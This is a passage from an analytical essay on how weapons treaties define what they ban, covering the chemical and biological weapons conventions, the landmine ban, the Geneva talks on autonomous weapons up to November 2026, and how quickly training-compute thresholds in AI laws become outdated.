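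The gaps delayed routine controls on production and trade, but they did not make the attacks lawful. Any stock of Novichok held as a weapon was always illegal, and a party that owned one had to declare it. The Russian government has denied having such a programme or carrying out the attacks. It has not argued that the ban does not cover unlisted agents, as German lawyers once argued about cylinders. The general purpose criterion seems to have removed that legal excuse, so a government that breaks the rule can do little except dispute the facts.

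### Why a purpose is hard to prove

The League's experts anticipated this difficulty in their December 1932 report, where they called the intention to use a chemical in war "not susceptible of proof". A government might pay for a fertiliser plant to supply its farmers, although the plant also increased its capacity to make explosives. Large output or unusual stocks might raise suspicion, but a manufacturer could have innocent reasons for both, such as a product that had stopped selling.

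The quantity test helps more with chemicals than with diseases. A military-scale chemical attack takes tonnes of material, while testing masks takes very little, so an unexplained stockpile is strong evidence. Microbes multiply, so a small culture kept for vaccine research could become a large one fairly quickly. The committee noted in 1932 that every bacteriological laboratory and many hospitals had dangerous bacteria, and concluded that nobody could in practice prevent preparations for biological warfare.

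Forty years later, governments banned biological weapons in a treaty that did not provide for inspections. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its military saw little use for them. Several governments also thought an unverified ban was better than none. A party that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

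### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union, one of three governments that kept the convention's official documents, began to expand its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s whose official purpose was to make civilian medicines and vaccines. Some of its institutes did make them. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

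The convention's wording made this cover story useful because vaccine research is a peaceful purpose that gives a laboratory a reason to keep dangerous microbes, grow them and test them on animals.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the question stayed open for more than a decade. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement broke down within a few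 years, before Western visitors had gained access to the main military sites.

The Soviet program breached the convention, but not because the ban had fallen behind the technology. Soviet scientists used genetic engineering, which began in earnest the year after the convention opened for signature. Article I plainly covered the results, so tighter wording would not have prevented the breach.

The lack of inspections also hurts governments that may be keeping the rules. In 2001 the New York Times reported that American intelligence had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, containing no pathogen, to learn how such weapons worked. Officials called this defensive. Critics replied that the ban on "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" has no exception for defensive work. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Weapons* says states still dispute what this phrase means. In 2022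 Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Security Council for an investigation. Only China voted with Russia. The evidence was very weak, but there was no inspectorate to visit the laboratories and report what was in them.

The Biological Weapons Convention had 187 parties as of July 2024, but attempts to add inspections have made little progress. The parties began to study verification in 1991, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have required declarations and inspections. A small support unit, created in 2006, helps with administration but has no power to inspect. At the December 2022 review conference, the parties couldn't agree on a final declaration. The next conference is due in 2027.

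### What inspections added to the chemical ban

The chemical convention had 193 parties by the same date. Under it, they declare their weapons, destroy them while inspectors watch, and open parts of their chemical industry to inspection. Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year. Eight states declared stockpiles totaling 72,304 tonnes of chemicals, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. That was long after the deadline, which was ten years from 1997 with one possible extension to 2012, according to *Information About the Convention*, a guide from NACWC, the Indian government's authority for the treaty. Still, states have probably never destroyed so much of one kind of weapon under outside supervision.

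Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, attributes the strength of the chemical weapons ban to its inspectors and the stigma on the weapons as well as to its legal rules. The record of the biological weapons convention supports her view. That treaty defines its weapons in nearly the same way but has no inspections, and Moscow expanded a secret biological arsenal under it. Under the chemical ban, Moscow destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents.

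The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two cases also differed in other ways. The Soviet Union built up its biological programme during the Cold War, while Russia destroyed its chemical stocks afterwards, with foreign money. Russia and the United States also both had old, leaking chemical weapons that they were glad to get rid of. Congress had ordered most of the US stockpile destroyed in 1985, eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed.

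Inspectors are also much better at confirming that a state has destroyed what it declared than at finding what it hid. The OPCW certified the end of Russia's declared stockpile in September 2017, less than six months before the Salisbury attack. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. A challenge inspection might have helped. No party is known to have requested one, perhaps because a search that finds nothing would clear the suspect and embarrass the accuser.

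### The 1997 landmine ban

Earlier rules regulated landmines by type and safety feature. A 1980 protocol restricted mines delivered from a distance unless their location could be recorded or they had a mechanism to make them harmless later, as EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules* explains. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention, or Ottawa Convention, bans all antipersonnel mines, which it defines as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and that will injure or kill someone.

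This definition specifies the mine's function, or how it works on its victim, but not its mechanism. The word "proximity" avoids the gap that magnetic mines exposed in the 1907 naval convention. Since 2022, Russian forces in Ukraine have used a mine with a seismic sensor that detects footsteps, so nobody has to touch it. Russia is not a party to the treaty, but for any party such a mine would be as illegal as one with a pressure plate. Mines that a soldier sets off by remote control remain lawful because the victim does not trigger them.

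The definition exempts mines designed to be set off by vehicles, but some of these have fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off too. Parties disagree about whether the designer's intention or the actual effect determines whether such a mine is banned.

None of this explains the recent withdrawals. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the convention, citing the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. The three Baltic states ceased to be parties on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. About 160 parties remain. Ukraine could not leave this way, because a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the convention, and several other parties objected that the text does not allow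 this.

The five governments wanted the weapon that the convention describes, because it slows an invading army cheaply and the army they feared already used it. They did not claim that a new kind of mine fell outside the definition. In the terms of the earlier table, the main cause was military value. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the convention, so the threat did not compel every neighbour to leave.

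The form of the obligation may have contributed. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) contrasts the protocol, which works like a contract that one party's breach can end, with the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which bind each party whatever others do. The Ottawa Convention also binds its parties unconditionally, so it avoids the weakness of the Hague rules, which stopped binding everyone in a war once an outsider joined. But a party facing an enemy outside the treaty can't lawfully respond in kind unless it leaves. And because the convention's definition is hard to evade, a government that wants these mines can't stay in the treaty and buy weapons that fall just outside the definition, as navies did with cruisers.

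### Legal reviews and the Martens clause

Some rules cover new weapons without defining "weapon", such as the duty of legal review in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, which Watts quotes, a state must determine whether a new weapon's use would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts while the weapon is still being studied and developed, so in principle a lawyer can object before an army depends on it. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its air force reviews even cyber capabilities.

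The weakness is that each state judges its own weapons. Article 36 does not require states to publish the results of a review, or even to disclose that they carried one out, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure. A review also cannot be stricter than the law the reviewers apply. If no treaty covers a weapon, they must rely on the general principles of the law of war, and national manuals differ on how many there are. Watts counts five in the American manual, three in the Canadian and two in the German. At a 1974 meeting, some experts objected to the phrase "unnecessary suffering" because they considered all suffering in war unnecessary.

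The *Martens clause* is older and broader. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate at the Hague conference of 1899, proposed it to break a deadlock over the rights of people who resist an occupying army. Under the clause, people in cases the treaties don't cover remain protected by custom, the "laws of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience". At a minimum, a government cannot treat the absence of a ban as permission. Some lawyers go further and argue that public conscience alone can make a weapon illegal, but states have generally not accepted that. Nobody has settled how to measure public conscience or whose conscience counts.

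The International Court of Justice relied on the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, calling it an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. The judges also rejected the argument that nuclear weapons were exempt from the law of war because they were new. But they could not "conclude definitively" whether using one would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Nuclear weapons were by then fifty years old, and their effects were well documented. A ministry lawyer who reviews an untested weapon has far less evidence, and works for the government that wants to buy it.

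## What have the talks on autonomous weapons produced?

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Governments have been discussing rules for such weapons in Geneva since 2014. In September 2026 they agreed on a definition and a list of possible rules. In November they gave themselves two more years to turn these into an "instrument", which might not be a treaty.

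### Twelve years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 framework to which states added the blinding laser protocol. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus.

The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, which took place each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 the parties replaced these meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. They told the group in 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). That wording let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one work on the same draft.

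The group met for thirty days between 2024 and 2026. Its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a "rolling text" as delegations commented on it. Meanwhile, the convention's annual meetings had almost stopped working. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so the parties met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*). The experts nevertheless adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

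### What counts as choosing a target

The American military's directive on autonomous weapons defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting means choosing a particular object or person to attack, and engaging means using force against that target. In a 2024 submission, the United States argued against defining these weapons by levels of autonomy or other technical criteria, because advances in the field might make such criteria obsolete.

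The experts' December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), also describes what the weapon does. It covers weapons and linked components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025) reports that delegations had argued about the word "identify" that September. The word matters because a system has to do all three things to be covered, and a weapon that fires at whatever trips its sensor arguably does not identify a target.

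In the final week the delegates argued mainly about a proposed exception for systems when the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined the specific target, or a "specific group of targets". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the debate on 31 August, records Ireland's objection that this would create a loophole. The longer a weapon operates after launch, and the further it travels, the less the operator's original judgement is worth. Brazil therefore wanted the exception to apply only if the operator had also determined the moment and circumstances of the attack.

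Israel replied the next day that the important question was who chose the target. China pointed out that armies had used weapons that are "activated passively", presumably mines, since the First World War, and that their users cannot know exactly when they will fire. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of that day's debate, China thought Brazil's condition would cover many weapons that are not autonomous.

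Another United Nations transcript records how the chairman interpreted the definition before the group adopted its report. He said that a specific group means one that the attackers themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. If they name only a category and the system finds the targets within it, the definition still covers the system. He added that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals to base it on the system's design purpose or primary function. A government therefore can't escape the definition by giving a weapon a second purpose, as lawyers tried to do with the "sole object" test for gas shells.

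### Does "lethal" belong in the definition?

The experts' mandate refers to "lethal autonomous weapons systems". South Korea, Israel and Greece wanted the definition to specify that the system attacks "with lethal force". Belgium objected that this could exclude cyber weapons and weapons meant to injure. Panama said lethality has no legal basis in the law of war, which protects civilians from injury as well as death and protects their property. Switzerland suggested "with force" as a compromise.

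The delegates had already agreed on a separate paragraph that keeps a system within the definition even if someone uses it without killing anyone, for example to destroy an empty vehicle. Japan argued that, because of this paragraph, the phrase "with lethal force" would not limit the scope to weapons that cause deaths. The chairman's interpretation supports Japan's view. He said that the words "is capable of" also apply to the manner of attack, so a drone that could kill would count whatever its operator intended. The word "lethal" therefore seems to narrow the definition very little, though it might still exclude a system built only to disable people or equipment.

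### A mine, a missile and a list of targets

An influence mine fires when it senses a ship, and no person chooses which ship. A definition based on "select and engage" would seem to cover it, but the American directive exempts mines by name. If the definition also requires the weapon to "identify" its target, coverage depends on the type of mine. A simple magnetic mine can't tell a frigate from a tanker, so it is hard to say that it identifies its target. A mine that compares a ship's sound with stored recordings does identify its target. The new rules would then cover the mine that is better able to spare a tanker, but might not cover the cruder one.

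A missile that can recognise tanks raises a different problem. A soldier can fire it at a tank he has picked out, or send it to circle over an area until it finds one. The missile and its software are the same in both cases. The December draft seems to cover both uses, because the missile can choose a target. The September exception excludes the first use, which spares ordinary guided weapons. But it also means nobody can tell from a stockpile whether it contains autonomous weapons, because that depends on how soldiers will use them. This is a serious weakness in a ban on possession, though tolerable in a rule about use.

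Some software only recommends targets, and an officer approves each strike. Approving a recommendation every few seconds still counts as human intervention. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn et al., 2025) warns that such systems may not qualify as autonomous weapons, even if their use leads to many more civilian deaths.

The table shows whether each system would count as an autonomous weapon on the most natural reading of the three definitions.

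| System | American directive | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple magnetic mine | No, exempt | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Mine that recognises ships by sound | No, exempt | Probably | Probably |
| Missile fired at a tank the soldier chose | No | Probably | No |
| The same missile sent to search an area | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that recommends targets | No | No | No |

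None of these definitions is perfect, but the September text is at least as workable as "contact mine" was in 1907, and it should stay useful for longer. Ireland told the other delegations that looking for a watertight definition before negotiations was futile, which seems right. Governments can no longer plausibly blame the absence of a treaty on not having a definition.

### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

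Most supporters of a treaty want to ban the worst systems and limit all the others. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) welcomed this two-tier structure in the experts' draft.

Under the December draft, states may not use systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. They also may not make or stockpile systems that cannot be used lawfully, except a few for training and developing countermeasures. These bans mostly restate existing law, which already prohibits weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

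The limits on other systems are more specific. States should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning. They should also be able to switch it off in time, or else build it to destroy or disable itself, much as the 1907 convention required drifting mines to become harmless. But the drafters wrote "should" throughout, so even a treaty with this wording might not make these measures compulsory.

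In August the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, a phrase from the landmine ban, or that use a target profile representing people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. The second would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude a bus carrying troops, which is a lawful target only temporarily and may be back in civilian service by the time the weapon strikes.

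Negotiators had removed the restriction to objects that are military by nature, which appeared in earlier drafts. These two rules would change what armies may do much more than the rest of the draft would, which is probably why they were so hard to agree on. After the September session, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

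### Human control as a standard

The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the weapons, while many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". Both are rules of conduct, so better sensors or processors would not make them obsolete.

The term "human control" is also vague enough for governments with opposite aims to accept. Russia agrees that human control is important but wants each state to decide on its form. Türkiye put on record that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every stage. Varella writes in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025) that Article 36, a British campaign group, has treated "human control" as shorthand that needs specific obligations behind it. The limits on area, duration and targets are attempts to supply those obligations.

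Compliance would be very hard to check. Whether a person controls a drone depends on its software, the operator's training and the orders for that mission, and an inspector can't see any of these by looking at the drone. Even the victims of an attack might not know whether a person had chosen them.

The standard would also restrict armies most where autonomy is most useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these weapons could operate where an enemy has disrupted communications. The draft does not require a permanent radio link, because an operator can set narrow limits before launch. But an army that expects jamming would have to accept shorter searches and fewer targets than its weapons could handle. The submarine rules of the 1930s required a similar sacrifice from navies, and no major navy made it during the war.

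### What the main governments want

American policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States helped draft the experts' text but opposes committing itself to a binding treaty. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions and that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

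China's position is less clear. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it described them as weapons that could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately and could evolve beyond what people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrain very little. In September 2026 China asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone. India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023 and has argued that a binding treaty would be premature.

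Support for negotiations has grown quickly elsewhere. Varella counted 42 states ready in September 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, put the number at over 70 by August 2026, including 66 parties to the convention. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that much of this increase came during one week of talks in March, when a group of African states joined.

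### The November conference

In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, went further. The ICRC said that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Such resolutions show how much support there is, but are not binding.

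The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations, and around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

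After negotiating through the night, the parties agreed on a compromise early on 21 November. The expert group has two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

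Both descriptions are fair. The parties have moved from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to the instrument itself. But they have promised only to try, as the American and Soviet governments did in the ABM Treaty's clause on future technology. Any party can still block the result in 2028.

The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without waiting for consensus. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention had produced only modest restrictions. They got a much stronger text, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The countries that lead in developing autonomous weapons would probably also stay out of a treaty made this way. The need for consensus explains why the parties have no treaty, but it is less of a reason why the leading military powers are unrestrained, since they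 could refuse to join any treaty that a majority adopted.

### Is it too late for a pre-emptive ban?

Some autonomous weapons are decades old. Many warships carry guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects. Both target objects rather than people, and those objects are nearly always military.

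Evidence about newer weapons is patchier. United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link, but did not establish whether one had killed anyone autonomously. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that keep steering towards a target after jamming cuts the operator's link. The operator normally picks the target first, so the September exception would probably exclude these drones from the definition. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, relays activists' claims that drones able to choose their own targets have seen limited use in conflict zones, and adds that they have not been widely deployed. Investigators can seldom tell from a wrecked drone who chose its target, so actual use could be higher than these reports suggest.

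It is therefore too late for a pre-emptive ban on all autonomous weapons, but the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that choose people to attack would still come before most armies depended on them. Renic's advice on timing would favour adopting that narrower ban now, although the leading air powers turned against the balloon ban at a similar stage.

Two more years could matter a good deal, because an army might be able to give its drones the ability to search for targets largely through software. A drone that follows a target its operator has marked already has most of the equipment it needs. Bangladesh's delegate warned in August that delay could let technology overtake what the experts had agreed, and described arms control as "a calculation of security". If the parties agree on a binding protocol in 2028, they will still have to ratify it before it takes effect.

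## How fast do numerical thresholds for AI go out of date?

Governments took twelve years to agree on a description of an autonomous weapon. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York avoided most of that difficulty with frontier AI by identifying models by the computation used to train them. Their laws are domestic or regional and mostly require safety measures and disclosure, but they are good evidence of how quickly a numerical threshold in a treaty would go out of date. Treaty proposals use the same measure, with strict limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

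### Why lawmakers count computation

A developer can estimate the compute needed to train most language models by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then multiplying by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations (FLOP).

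Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of capability. They related the two quantities with the equation

C = k log F + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute and k is the gain from extra computation. The remaining term, b, represents the quality of the algorithms and data. If b stays the same, each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount of capability. A legal threshold fixes F, but engineers keep raising b, so the same F gives a more capable model every year.

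### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Such a model counts as posing "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. The developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks but may argue that the model is an exception and poses no such risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) points to this power as a way to cover a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

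California's law, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold, and Davis Polk notes that it also counts later training. In both states, developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

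| Law | Threshold | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The Commission adopts a delegated act, unless the European Parliament or the member states object |
| California | 10^26 operations | The legislature passes a new law, with yearly advice from the state's technology department from 2027 |
| New York | 10^26 operations | The legislature amends the act |

The European procedure should be the quickest, since the Commission does not need new legislation. Under Article 51, it must also take account of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". In California, an amendment to an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and the law that followed, *California SB 53* (2025), provides only for advice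 on updating the definition. Its drafters knew the definition might become too narrow, and included a finding that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

New York has already narrowed its definition once. The original act also covered models made from a frontier model by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act dropped that part and kept only the compute threshold.

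### The ageing calculation

Suppose regulators fear a particular capability and set the threshold at the amount of computation developers initially need to reach it. If that amount then falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will be a tenth of the threshold after 12 ÷ log₁₀(*r*) months. The table applies this formula to four published estimates of *r*.

| Fall per year | Time to halve | Time to fall tenfold | Needed two years later for what first took 10^25 FLOP |
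|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16× | 3.0 months | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could reach the feared capability after about two years while staying at a tenth of the legal limit.

Treaty procedures are slow by this standard. In the twenty months it took to list the Novichok agents, the computation needed for a fixed AI capability would fall about 6-fold at the slowest rate and about 900-fold at the fastest. If negotiators set the limit lower at the start to allow for a 900-fold fall, it would be about 10^22 FLOP instead of 10^25. One leading AI chip could do that much computation in roughly ten months, so inspectors would have to watch almost everyone who trains a model.

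### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The estimate of 3× a year comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. It covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It measured only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. Older work found similar or slower rates. *GATE* (2025) lists halving times of 16 months from a 2020 paper and about 9 months from a 2022 paper.

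Ho, Denain and colleagues used the equation above to get 6×. They first estimated k from families of models that shared the same training recipe, then calculated how fast b had risen among the leading models. Their estimate of k is the weak point because they had enough data for only three families, all made by Meta, with four models in each. Two families imply rates of 4× and 5× a year, and the third implies 20×. The full range runs from 1×, which would mean no progress, to 50×.

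The higher figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed an international limit on training. Using a simpler method than Ho's, the author found the least computation any model had used to reach each score on a commercial index of AI capability, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across scores was 16× a year, and an average using the author's own weights was about 60×. But the rates for individual scores ranged from 2× to nearly 30,000×, and the highest of these is hard to believe. The author's overall estimate was 20×, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 2× and 200×.

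A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on two models developed with unusually large amounts of computation. When the author recalculated without them, the weighted average was 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable, because the results changed so much with choices that should not matter. Even so, the critic forecast a fall of about 13× over the following year, much closer to MIRI's median than to the old figure of 3×.

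The gap arises partly because the studies measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, or how quickly developers can repeat an achievement with less computation. The other studies mainly tried to measure how much better algorithms push the best models forward. Catch-up is faster because latecomers know the goal is possible and can train on outputs from the leader's model. MIRI included these distilled models, which Ho, Denain and colleagues left out of their main estimate. MIRI also scored reasoning models at their highest effort without counting the extra computation they use when they run, which makes their training look more efficient than it was.

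Newer estimates still differ. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of 10× a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 50×, and says that the guess might change from day to day. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relies on estimates close to 3×, including one based on the falling price of using AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×.

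Catch-up is the more relevant measure for a treaty limit meant to keep a known capability out of reach, so the 3× figure is probably too optimistic. But some of the catch-up depends on copying stronger models, and that part would end if a treaty stopped anyone from training such models.

A limit could also change the rate of progress. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run. If most advances work this way, developers held below a limit would miss many of the gains, and the limit would age more slowly than the table suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this argument but adds that a lasting limit might lead researchers to develop better methods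 for small training runs. Warship designers responded similarly when a treaty held them to 10,000 tons. Past rates come from a period when developers could keep scaling up, and nobody has yet measured progress under a binding limit.

### What a count of training compute leaves out

Efficiency estimates compare the computation needed to train a model, but developers can also get more out of a finished model by using more computation each time it runs. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can have it attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best result. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the main threshold rules attaches duties to this kind of computation. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more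 computation when it runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expresses doubt that the EU's phrase about computation used "for training" can be read to cover this.

Distillation weakens the measure in another way, because a law that counts only the distilled model's training would miss most of the computation behind it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 per cent of the original's performance and took 3 per cent as much computation to train. However, a distilled model mainly reproduces what the original model can already do, so a threshold could still cover the first model to reach a new capability. New York's original definition explicitly covered distilled models as well, so its removal is a loss.

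Thresholds also apply to each model separately, however many copies of it work together. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run. If one copy needs eight chips, the 10,000 chips that trained it could run 1,250 copies at once. Developers can divide a task among those copies and give them tools and a shared memory, which may let them do things a single copy cannot. None of this adds to the computation counted for training. But running thousands of copies takes a large data centre, and Barnett says inspectors may already be watching the places where run-time computation happens on a dangerous scale.

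### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds see training compute as an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. A developer has to reserve chips and money months ahead, so it knows before training begins whether it will exceed the threshold. Regulators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but they can check the compute figure against hardware and electricity use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the EU's threshold as one of several ways to identify a risky model, but currently the most concrete.

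*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is strongest against a rule that treats every model below the threshold as safe, because a filter that misses dangerous models is no use, however little it costs. It matters less for a filter that sometimes catches harmless models, since their developers can argue for an exemption. Ansari's view that thresholds are a useful first screen but not enough on their own seems to me to fit the evidence.

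A fixed threshold can also be too low for one purpose and too high for another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the largest models has grown about 5× a year, or tenfold in about 17 months, so a threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to keep rising. But reaching any particular dangerous capability takes less computation over time, so a threshold meant to catch that capability has to keep falling.

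The EU's threshold has already drawn complaints that it is too low. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular review periods. The Commission can change the threshold quickly, without new legislation. But by April 2026, when tens of models were about to pass the threshold, the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

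### Chip export controls

The American government has revised its technical limits on AI hardware several times. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It set limits on how fast chips exchange data and on a performance score, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

| Date | American rule | Chip concerned |
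|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed if the score reaches 4,800 and data transfer between chips reaches 600 gigabytes a second | Nvidia's A800 and H800 cut data transfer to 400 |
| October 2023 | Licence needed at 4,800 whatever the transfer speed, or at 1,600 for chips that pack enough performance into their area | Nvidia's H20 scored about 2,370 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 and chips that match its memory or transfer speed | H20 sales stopped until the government relented that summer |
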